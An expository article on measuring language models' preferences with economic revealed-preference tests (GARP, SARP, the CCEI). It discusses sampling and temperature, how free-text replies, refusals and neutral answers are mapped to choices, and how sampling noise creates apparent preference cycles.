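# What counts as a language model's choice in revealed-preference experiments

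## Revealed preference and how a language model produces an answer

Revealed preference is a method in economics for inferring what people prefer from what they choose, rather than from what they say. If a shopper buys apples when pears cost the same, that is evidence that the shopper ranks apples above pears. Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938 to study how households spend a budget. Later economists developed a test of whether a single ranking of the options could have produced all of a person's recorded choices.

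Researchers now apply the same test to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model to divide a budget between goods, or to pick one option from a short list, and check the answers for consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an early case from 2023, in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 allocate budgets in the domains of risk, time, social preferences and food.

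A language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, and for some models the experimenter can also look up how probable each answer was. Researchers therefore need a rule, here called a convention, for deciding what counts as the model's choice. Economists who study people have mostly managed without stating one, partly because of the theory and partly because people differ from models as subjects.

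### Rankings inferred from choices

A shopper buys only apples and pears. In the first week, apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and the shopper spends 9 on four apples and one pear. In the second week, the prices swap, and the shopper spends 9 on one apple and four pears. Each week, the other basket would have cost only 6, so the first purchase is evidence that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second purchase is evidence of the opposite. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

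The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this to longer chains. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it with two relations. A shopper reveals a preference for bundle X over bundle Y by buying X when Y costs no more, and a strict preference if Y costs less. A record of purchases satisfies GARP if, whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from X to Y, no purchase reveals a strict preference for Y over X.

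Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains it. A utility function assigns each bundle a number, and it explains the record if every purchased bundle has at least as high a number as any other bundle the shopper could have afforded at the time. Without the requirement that the function be increasing, or some similar restriction, any record could be explained by a constant function, which describes a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles. Requiring the function to be concave as well doesn't rule out any more records.

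The theorem also supplies a procedure. With $x_t$ for the bundle in purchase $t$ and $p_t$ for the prices, look for numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t).$$

Roughly, $u_t$ is the utility of bundle $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the extra utility from one more unit of money at that purchase. A standard linear program finds such numbers or shows that none exist. If they exist, they give a utility function that fits the data, though usually many others fit equally well. Andrews concludes that a language model whose answers pass this test cannot fail any other test of utility maximization on the same data, and that passing is not evidence that the utility function is a good one to have.

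Many experiments on models use menus without prices, where the usual test is the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP). Picking one option from a menu reveals a strict preference for it over everything else on the menu, and SARP requires that these preferences never form a cycle. A chooser who takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea violates it. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) describe the test as building a ranking from the top down. Each step finds an option that no choice has revealed to be worse than another remaining option, places it next in the ranking, and removes it. The three drinks fail at the first step because each has been revealed to be worse than another.

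SARP assumes that any chooser, human or language model, has strict preferences, while GARP allows ties. Someone who likes the three drinks equally and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle one time in four, and the SARP test will count that cycle as inconsistency.

### From scores to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt asks for only the letter A or B, so the relevant scores are the logits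 of those two letters.

A formula called softmax turns logits into token probabilities. With $u_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ for the temperature,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Suppose the logit of A is higher than that of B by 1 and the other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature 1 the model answers A with probability 0.73. Halving the temperature doubles the effective gap and raises the probability to 0.88, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.62. The logits are the same in all three cases. (The formula has the shape of a random utility model from economics, and Buchanan and Foster read it as one.)

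The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position. A sample is one complete response to one prompt. If the prompt forces a one-letter reply, only one draw in the sample matters. A paragraph takes a hundred or more draws, and each depends on all the earlier ones.

This dependence matters for recent models, which write out reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model's reasoning argues for portfolio A 60 percent of the time and for B otherwise, and the model always ends with the letter it argued for. The model will choose A in about 60 percent of samples. But in any one sample, the letter it gives has a probability close to 1 by the time the model reaches it, because the randomness was in the reasoning. Buchanan and Foster avoid the issue by requiring the answer as the first token, and they compare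 the resulting choices to fast, associative judgement in people. Allowing reasoning can also change the result. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used additional reasoning tokens complied substantially better with the axioms of expected utility.

Commercial interfaces return different answers to the same prompt even when the temperature is set to 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. At that setting the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so in theory every repetition gives the same answer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the answers differ because a server processes many users' prompts together in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and rounding then shifts the logits slightly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources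 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that in a reasoning model, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across several models and types of graphics processor and found them negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. That range is a problem for preference experiments because it includes the close choices.

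This matters more for some models than for others. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated willingness to pay from one run of its questions at temperature 0 and from ten runs at temperature 0.7. The single run was generally representative of the ten, but the spread among the ten depended heavily on the model.

A language model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones unless someone supplies one. An experimenter can therefore ask the same question in a thousand new conversations without the earlier answers affecting the later ones. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) used this to run 400 separate sessions, 100 for each of two conditions on each of two models, and treated each session as the counterpart of one human participant.

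### One chooser and one act per menu

The classical tests take as input a choice function, which pairs each menu with the one option the chooser took from it. All the choices must come from the same chooser. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that applying the tests to language models means treating the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the bundle. Afriat's theorem doesn't specify how to do this when a single prompt gives a probability distribution over texts.

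Revealed-preference tests will run on data from asking a model each question once, but random variation in the answers can make its preferences look inconsistent. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and tea over juice, each with probability 0.8. These probabilities fit the ranking tea, coffee, juice. If we draw one answer per pair, the three answers still form a cycle 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 for the cycle in one direction, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 for the other).

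Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, considers a chooser with a true ranking whose observed choices contain random error. If the errors are independent and the menus are drawn at random, the probability of a fully consistent record falls toward 0 as the number of choices grows. Human experiments are short enough to limit this effect. By de Clippel and Rozen's count, a complete test of ten options would take 1,013 menus, more than any person would sit through. Models don't have this limit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested its models on 500 random scenarios per game. On records of that length, a pass or fail based on single samples may depend as much on the number of questions as on the model.

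Economists have found similar variation in people's choices. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, review decades of experiments in which the same person, facing the same options again, chose differently. Some economists attribute this to fluctuating preferences, others to mistakes around a fixed preference. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that a wish to randomize is another cause. In their own experiment, 71 percent of participants changed their answer even when the repetitions came in a row and participants had been told to expect them. They did so almost only on questions where neither option was clearly better. They also thought for a long time about the first repetition and hardly at all about the rest, as if they were following a plan they had made at the start.

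A plan of that kind needs memory, so repeated trials on a person are never quite separate observations. *Attraction to similar options* repeated each basic choice between two lotteries eight times and shifted the amounts and probabilities by 1 or 2 each time to keep subjects from memorizing their answers, but this meant the question was no longer exactly the same. With a model, experimenters can avoid the problem by asking the identical question in fresh conversations, where no sample can affect another.

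The other large difference between language models and people is that researchers can sometimes read a model's choice probabilities directly. An economist can only estimate a person's chance of picking A from a handful of trials. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Buchanan and Foster read the logits, which determine the probabilities. The companies behind the leading proprietary models hide the logits, so Buchanan and Foster estimated those models' probabilities from repeated samples, as they would have with people.

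Better access still does not settle whose choices these are. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes two sources of randomness in choice data: different people may want different things, or one person may choose differently on different occasions. Experimenters who study people can tell these apart because they know which person gave each answer. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) asked its subjects the same two questions about snacks ten times, and most answered consistently. Nine of them always ranked Fruit Snacks above 3 Musketeers above M&M's, and six always ranked them in the reverse order. If the answers of these fifteen people were pooled, they would look like the answers of one person who favors Fruit Snacks 60 to 40.

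Samples from a model aren't labeled by decision-maker. *Mimicry without understanding* counts each session as a separate agent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats the model as one agent but examines whether its repeated choices mix several rankings, much like the pooled choices of the snack eaters. Andrews, who wants the axioms to apply to a single decision-maker, advises giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch. All three approaches are reasonable, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same outputs.

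An experimenter can therefore count several things as the model's choice: a single sample, the modal answer (the option chosen most often when the same question is repeated), the choice frequencies, or the token probabilities behind them. The experimenter can also combine answers across different wordings of the question or across personas, the characters that a prompt can ask a model to speak as. Consistency scores computed from these are not interchangeable. In the drinks example, the modal answers never form a cycle, but single samples do 16 percent of the time. SARP cannot be applied to the frequencies without a rule for turning them into choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) uses a rule that Peter Fishburn introduced in 1978, which counts an option as chosen if its probability is at least some fixed fraction of the highest one. If tea has probability 0.8 and coffee 0.2,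 tea alone is chosen when the fraction is 1, but the two tie when it is one quarter.

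## Deciding which outputs count as choosing an option

A language model outputs text, but tests such as SARP apply to choices among options. An experimenter must first decide which outputs count as choosing each option, such as tea or coffee. This is easy if every reply is a single letter, but harder when the model answers in a sentence, declines to answer, or suggests something that wasn't offered. Two experimenters who classify those replies differently can infer different preferences from the same outputs.

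### From text to options

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, worked out a formal treatment. They gave 28 models 680 ambiguous moral dilemmas and 687 clear-cut ones, each with two possible actions. Their central quantity, the action likelihood, is the total probability of all the responses that express a choice of a given action:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x).$$

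Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is a possible response, and $c(a)$ is the set of responses that mean "I choose $a$". The replies "B", "(B)" and a sentence describing option B belong to $c(\text{B})$, so their probabilities are added together.

Nobody can compute this sum directly. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, and many companies don't reveal token probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues therefore estimate it. They draw $M$ samples, use a mapping function $g$ to assign each one to an action, and take the share that lands on $a$:

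$$\hat p(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[g(x, s_m) = a].$$

They drew ten samples per question form for the ambiguous dilemmas and five for the others, at temperature 1. Their rule-based mapping function checked first for an exact match with the requested answer, then for common variants they had noticed in early trials, and finally for a match after reducing words to their stems. A clustering algorithm or a second language model could also do this mapping.

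One of their dilemmas concerns a friend with a gambling addiction who is about to squander all their money. Option A is to let the friend gamble, and option B is to freeze the friend's account. Suppose the model is sampled ten times. Four responses are the letter B, two are the letter A, one repeats the text of option B, and one reads "I'd freeze it." The ninth is a refusal, "I cannot make that decision for you." The tenth is neither option, "I'd ask the bank to set a spending limit." The share of choices for freezing the account depends on the scoring rule.

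| Scoring rule | Samples counted | Share for freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Only a bare letter counts | 6 | 0.67 |
| Any phrasing counts, and the last two replies drop out | 8 | 0.75 |
| Any phrasing counts, and all ten stay in the denominator | 10 | 0.60 |
| The spending limit counts as freezing, and the refusal drops out | 9 | 0.78 |
| The last two replies count as half a choice for each option | 10 | 0.70 |

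The formula as written gives 0.60, and the two action likelihoods sum to only 0.8 because the other 0.2 goes to answers that pick neither action. In practice, Scherrer and colleagues excluded invalid answers, which gives 0.75. The 0.60 estimates how often the model will answer "freeze the account" when asked, and the 0.75 estimates how often it picks that option when it picks either action. Freezing is the more likely choice under every rule here, but the rule could change the result when the two options are closer, for instance if a model tends to answer A with a bare letter and argue for B in full sentences.

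When a model gave no valid answer to a question form, Scherrer and colleagues set the likelihood to 0.5. A model that refuses ten times out of ten therefore gets the same score as one that picks each action five times. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, kept this rule when they tested 22 newer models. Their mapping function sorts replies into four outcomes (the two actions, a refusal, or an invalid reply), using a language model to classify those its rules can't. Refusals and invalid replies made up less than 5 percent of replies for most models, with Llama-2-7B-Chat a clear outlier, so the 0.5 rule probably changed little. It could still affect one of their measures, the share of dilemmas on which a model is close to evenly split, because a dilemma that a model refuses in every question form counts as an even split.

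Experimenters can also try to prevent refusals before they map outputs to options. Scherrer and colleagues told the models that an answer must not begin with "I cannot". Some models refused anyway, and Claude v1.3 replied that one question "prompts me to give an unethical answer". Some of the smallest models copied the words "I cannot" from the instruction and continued with random text. Scherrer and colleagues did not count these outputs as refusals, though a simple keyword search would have.

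### Letters, free text, fixed formats and actions

When a model replies with a single letter, experimenters need almost no interpretation to tell which option it chose. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes two states of the world and tells the model to respond with only "A" or "B". Its version for reasoning models lets them think first and asks for a last line such as "Answer: A", from which the experimenters take the letter. With one-letter replies, experimenters can also skip sampling and read the probabilities of the two letters at the first token, though these can disagree with the answer the model goes on to write.

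Small changes to the required reply format can shift the results. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked models survey questions, such as how important religion is in their lives, and required them to reply with either an option's number or its exact text. Switching between these formats, or reversing the direction of the scale, often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

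Free text doesn't restrict a model to a fixed set of answers, but it requires a more complicated mapping function. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared free text with multiple choice on questions about preferences that the given information leaves undetermined. Across four models, the two formats gave clearly different results (non-overlapping 95 percent intervals) in 39 of 79 comparisons. The effect of format varied so much between tasks that a single average would have been misleading.

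In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, Gambee (2026) ran a similar comparison on preferences between tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose one task from each pair, drawn from a list of twelve. Five of the tasks were benign, such as writing a short poem, and five were harmful, such as designing a lethal virus. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Gambee worded each comparison five ways and collected answers in two formats. In the first, the model wrote up to 1,000 tokens of free text, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, labeled the text with the option chosen, if any. In the second, Gambee used structured output, a setting that forces the reply into a fixed format, which here allowed only the listed options.

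Gambee then fitted a rating to each task, with "Do nothing" fixed at zero, so a positive rating means a model tends to choose the task over doing nothing. Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats and for both models. But the ratings differed substantially in size, and for some tasks the confidence intervals from the two formats did not overlap.

Part of the difference comes from refusals. Ten of the 66 possible pairs contained two harmful tasks, and in free text both models frequently declined to choose between tasks they disliked. Asked to pick between a text denying the Holocaust and a plan for indoctrinating students, Haiku refused both and added, "I don't have hidden preferences between bad options." The free-text ratings of the harmful tasks therefore rest on fewer comparisons and have much wider intervals. Structured output produces a choice for these pairs too, but only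 by ruling out the answer the model would otherwise have given. Suppose a model would refuse with probability 0.90, choose the first task with probability 0.06 and the second with probability 0.04. If the software blocks every reply except the two options, the data will show a 60 to 40 preference for the first task. Gambee suggests that the formats may also differ because free text gives a model more room to reason before it decides.

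Gambee also used structured output to compare sequences of two tasks. The rating of a sequence correlated with the sum of the ratings of its parts, as it should if the ratings measure something stable. One odd exception was that Haiku's rating for doing nothing was lower than its ratings for many single tasks but higher than its ratings for sequences of those same tasks. The experiment had no free-text version, so we can't tell whether the pattern holds when a model is free to decline.

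A menu of responses can also leave out what the model would have said without one. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations and collected ratings of each listed response, choices between pairs of responses, and free answers with no list. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response that offered support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons, and the model's free answer was about legal options and safety. For each format, *STONIC* ranked ten basic values by how strongly each model's answers expressed them. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and free answers and 0.50 between choices and free answers.

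They then added each model's free answer to the menu alongside the listed responses. On a scale from −1 (always choosing the listed response) to 1 (always choosing the model's own answer), the median score was 0.79 among the 17 configurations that met their criteria. The models may just recognize and favor their own style of writing. But if the result reflects what the models prefer, the original forced choices only ranked options that the models would have passed over for their own answers.

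In all of these formats, the model names an option and nothing happens as a result. Gambee's models, for example, never had to write the poem they chose. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let models explore an environment in which choices carried costs and rewards, and compared their behavior with their stated preferences. The two generally correlated, but only for certain models, and more strongly in some conditions than in others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five leading models' preferences between entities such as charities, then tested whether these preferences affected other behavior. The preferences predicted which donations the models recommended, but their effects on task performance were mixed or absent. An experimenter who counts effort as the choice may therefore find no preference, even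 when the model's recommendations show a clear one.

### Refusals, ties and "it depends"

A model that picks neither option may rank the two equally, be unable to compare them, need more information, or object to the question. If the experiment forces it to pick one, researchers can't see any of these from its choice.

Khan and colleagues showed how much this can matter. Earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues had used forced choices and concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no middle, the model favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale it answered "No preference" in 100 percent of comparisons. (They averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility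 curves, so this reproduces the general finding and not the method.)

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem across 24 models by comparing two rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. For the stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values should generally take priority and ranked the values by how often they won. For the revealed ranking, they gave the model 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. They ranked the values by Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, calculated from these wins and losses. They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

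Each side of the comparison could use forced choice or expanded choice, which adds the answers "equal preference" and "depends". GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into the four categories. With expanded choice, the share of neutral answers to the stated-preference questions ranged from 48.2 percent to 100 percent across models. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "equal preference" in about 70 percent of cases. Versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral almost every time on the dilemmas.

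| Stated values | Revealed values | Correlation between the two rankings | Its association with model capability (16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Expanded | Forced | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

On their own, the second version's results might suggest that models largely act on the values they state, and that more capable models do so more, but the third version's results support neither claim.

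Part of this pattern comes from how Mahajan and colleagues treated neutral answers. They excluded these answers from both rankings because including them would have produced too many ties to rank 16 values. In the stated ranking, this removes comparisons on which the model has no firm view, and the remaining comparisons agree better with its choices. The expanded questions also had new, more uniform wording, which may account for some of the improvement. In the revealed ranking, excluding neutral answers can remove nearly all the data. Mahajan and colleagues left out models that were neutral more than 99 percent of the time, so a ranking of 16 values could rest on as few as 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. A ranking from so little data is mostly noise. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so slightly negative values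 are unsurprising. The low correlations in the third version are therefore weak evidence that the models' choices conflict with their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this case and recommend modeling neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

Mahajan and colleagues also used deterministic decoding, with the temperature at 0. At this setting, a model that assigns probability 0.40 to "depends", 0.35 to the first action and 0.25 to the second answers "depends" every time. It counts as fully neutral, although at temperature 1 it would choose an action in 60 percent of samples. They point out that their rankings are very stable across identical runs, but this stability follows from the decoding setting and doesn't show that the preferences are strong.

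In a final experiment, they put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told the model to follow that order in the dilemmas. This rarely made the models' choices match their stated values more closely, and it consistently made the Claude models' choices match less closely.

Neutral options mattered much less in other experiments. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option rarely shifted preferences by more than 5 percentage points, and that when models committed to an answer, their preferences closely matched those under forced choice. *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier studies of response formats and finds that they disagree even on the direction of the effect. One reported that forced answers are close to random once option order and labels are corrected for, while another reported that cultural leanings get stronger when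 the fixed options are removed.

Offering a neutral option doesn't guarantee that models will use it correctly. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* included problems with no valid solution, where "none of the above" was the right answer. GPT-5.2 chose it 61 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3 percent, though no model chose it when a solution existed. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that changing only the order of the options switched 7.8 percent of items between an answer and an abstention. The overall abstention rate barely changed, so it would not have revealed these switches.

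### Forcing, dropping or keeping non-answers

Economists call a preference complete if the chooser can compare every pair of options, even if only to judge them equal. In a forced-choice experiment, every pair gets a winner because the model is told to pick one, so the data look complete whether or not the model can compare every pair.

Forcing a choice can also create inconsistency. Suppose a chooser prefers coffee with a biscuit to coffee alone but can't decide between either of these and tea. These preferences are coherent. But if the chooser is forced to choose and picks at random whenever tea is involved, one time in four the recorded choices will form a cycle, with coffee chosen over tea, tea over coffee with a biscuit, and coffee with a biscuit over coffee.

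Researchers still have good reasons to force a choice. The classical tests assume that the chooser takes something from every menu, and forced choices distinguish between options that a model would otherwise reject together, which is why Gambee collected them. An AI agent acting for a user also often has to pick one option. A neutral answer may also come from training, since developers teach assistants to avoid taking sides on sensitive questions. We would expect GPT-4o's unanimous "No preference" from a model that values all lives equally, but also from one that has learned to say that it does.

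The best argument for allowing non-answers and then dropping them comes from experiments on people. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) had subjects choose between real goods. One group had to choose every time, and the other could pay a small cost to put off the decision. The researchers tested whether choices satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference, which a subject violates by choosing X from one menu and Y from another when both menus offered X and Y. With deferrals excluded, 72 percent of subjects who could defer never violated the axiom, compared with 56 percent of those who could not. If people choose erratically when they have no real preference, letting them decline makes the remaining choices a more accurate record of their preferences.

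But a record with fewer choices also has fewer chances to contain a violation. Suppose the chooser who picks at random among three drinks, and so produces a cycle one time in four, now declines each question with probability one half. It answers all three questions only one time in eight, so the cycle rate falls to about 3 percent even though the chooser is no more rational than before. Dropping non-answers makes measured consistency depend on which questions the model chose to answer, so the test is not equally hard for two models that refuse at different rates. A fair comparison would score both models on the pairs that both answered, or randomly delete answers from the model that refused less often until both records are missing the same share.

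The remaining policy is to keep non-answers as data. An "equal" reply can count as a tie, which GARP permits. But a model that calls everything a tie will then pass GARP, just as a constant utility function explains any record of purchases. "Depends" and refusals fit better with a theory in which some pairs have no ranking. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that such a theory better explained their second group. Under this theory, people choose an option only if they prefer it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise defer. Gerasimou (2021) designed an experiment to distinguish indifference from indecision, and concluded that theories of choice can describe people more accurately if they allow for both. Applying this distinction to a model requires a mapping function that separates ties from refusals, as the one in *Mind the Gap* separates "equal" from "depends".

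When a model's choice between its own answer and a listed one changes with the order of presentation, Chetvergov and colleagues score it as zero and include it in the average. They count replies that their software can't read as missing, and report a result only if at least 80 percent of the replies were usable in every set of situations. In their main test, of whether ratings predict choices, 18 of the 35 configurations had no usable data. Fifteen of the 35 were base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Looser rules for matching replies to options might have produced scores for some of the configurations without usable data, but those scores would have partly measured how the experimenters interpreted unclear replies.

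## One answer per question, or the most common of many

An experimenter has to decide how many times to ask each question. Economists usually ask a person once and take the answer as the choice, and many experiments on language models do the same. Other experiments repeat the question and take the most common answer. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and taking more samples doesn't always make a model look more consistent.

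### Scoring a record of single answers

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a record of purchases with one small slip fails it just as a chaotic record does. Budget experiments therefore usually report the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s. It relaxes the rule for what a purchase reveals. For some number $e$ between 0 and 1, buying bundle $x_t$ at prices $p_t$ reveals a preference for it over bundle $x_s$ only if

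$$p_t\cdot x_s \le e\,(p_t\cdot x_t).$$

With $e = 1$, this is the ordinary rule. With $e = 0.95$, a purchase counts as evidence of a preference over another bundle only if that bundle was at least 5 percent cheaper. Lowering $e$ discards more of the evidence, which removes contradictions. The CCEI is the largest $e$ at which the remaining evidence satisfies GARP.

The shopper who bought apples and pears spent 9 each week when the other basket would have cost 6. The two purchases contradict each other as long as 6 is less than $9e$, so the CCEI is 6/9, or 0.67. If the other basket had cost 8.90, the purchases would still contradict each other, but the CCEI would be 0.99. The index depends on how much money the worst contradiction involves, so one large contradiction lowers it more than dozens of small ones.

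Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Drawing the prices at random avoids this. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) points out that the CCEI depends on which budgets the chooser faced, so scores from different designs are not comparable. It also gives an example of a chooser whose preferences become less stable without the CCEI falling.

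Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied the index to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. Each run of 25 tasks, answered once each at temperature 0, produced one CCEI score. They completed 100 runs in each of four domains, for a total of 10,000 decisions. They also gave the tasks to 347 people.

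Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain contained no violation of GARP, whereas 99.9 percent of simulated subjects who divided the budget at random violated it. The average CCEI was above 0.99 in every domain and higher than the human average.

| Domain | GPT-3.5, original tasks | People, original tasks | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, eleven listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
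| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The last two columns come from robustness checks. In one, the researchers wrote each price as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", leaving the budgets unchanged. In the other, the model picked from eleven listed allocations. Both changes lowered the model's scores considerably, and more than they lowered people's. Telling the model to answer as someone of a particular age, gender, education or ethnic background made no difference.

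Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 also left the average CCEI almost unchanged. This is limited evidence of stable preferences, because if randomness moves an allocation by only a few points, the resulting contradictions involve little money and hardly lower the CCEI. The preferences estimated from each run did vary more at higher temperatures. Chen and colleagues also dropped invalid answers, which rose to 4.7 percent at temperature 0.5 and 9.8 percent at temperature 1.

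Their significance tests treat each of the 100 runs as a separate subject when comparing them with a sample of people. But runs of one model at temperature 0 are closer to repeated measurements of one chooser, and they vary little partly because of that setting. Andrews adds that two goods and fairly few budgets leave less room for violations than a richer design would. Rawat finds that revealed-preference results for language models vary with the prompt, domain, model and model version, so scores for GPT-3.5 are now mostly of historical interest.

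*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) used single answers on a larger scale, with 39 models. Each model rated five moral statements from 0 to 5, one of which was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In the first round, the model could give any ratings. In each of the next 160 rounds, it picked one of 100 complete sets of ratings. All 100 satisfied a linear constraint that worked like a budget, so the model had to trade a better rating on one statement against worse ratings on others. Seror recorded one answer per round and repeated a question, up to twice, only if the model refused or gave an unusable reply.

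The CCEIs ranged from 0.167 to 0.417. They can't be compared with GPT-3.5's much higher scores because the designs are too different. Seror drew the 100 options at random from a larger set, so a model's preferred answer was often missing, and even a perfectly consistent model could be forced into violations. He therefore ignored the absolute scores and compared each model with 1,000 artificial records, generated by picking at random from the same options in the same rounds.

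Two models, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored higher than at least 99 percent of their random records. Five more scored higher than at least 95 percent. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have reached the 95 percent mark by luck. Seven or more would have reached it only about three times in a thousand, assuming the models' results are independent. So it is unlikely that every model chose at random. But perhaps two of the seven reached the mark by luck, and the test can't identify which.

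The results for individual models are less reliable than the overall result. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, passed, while Llama 3.1 405B scored lower than 88 percent of its random records. OpenAI's gpt-4-0125-preview passed at the 5 percent level, but gpt-4-turbo-preview did not pass even at the 10 percent level, although the two names probably referred to the same model at the time. Five models scored lower than more than 95 percent of their random records, and chance alone would again produce about two such models. Some models may therefore have been choosing in a systematic way that the test counts as inconsistent.

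Others gave little sign of choosing. Several picked "Option 1" in every round, which amounts to random choice because the options were in random order. Mistral Medium picked option 11 in one round and called it "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences".

### How sampling noise creates cycles

On menus without prices there is no money to show that a contradiction is small, and random variation does more damage. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking and, for any pair of options, picks the better one with probability $p$. We ask about each pair among three options once. The answers form a cycle in one direction with probability $p^2(1-p)$ and in the other with probability $p(1-p)^2$, and the sum simplifies to

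$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

If a model picks the better option 90 percent of the time, 9 percent of triples will be cyclic. Ten options contain 120 triples, so about 11 of them will form cycles, even though the underlying ranking is consistent. Random answers produce cycles in 25 percent of triples, or 30 of the 120.

| Probability of picking the better option | Share of triples that are cyclic | Expected cyclic triples among ten options | Chance that all 45 answers fit one ranking |
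|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random) | 25% | 30 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.6 | 24% | 29 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.8 | 16% | 19 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 11 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | 7 in 10 |

The last column is the chance of passing SARP when the experimenter asks about every pair once. With ten options, a model that follows its ranking with probability 0.9 on each pair will fail 39 times out of 40, so we learn almost nothing from a failure. The share of cyclic triples is more informative, but it can't distinguish a weak ranking from no ranking. If the probability is 0.6, the expected number of cycles is only about one lower than for random answers.

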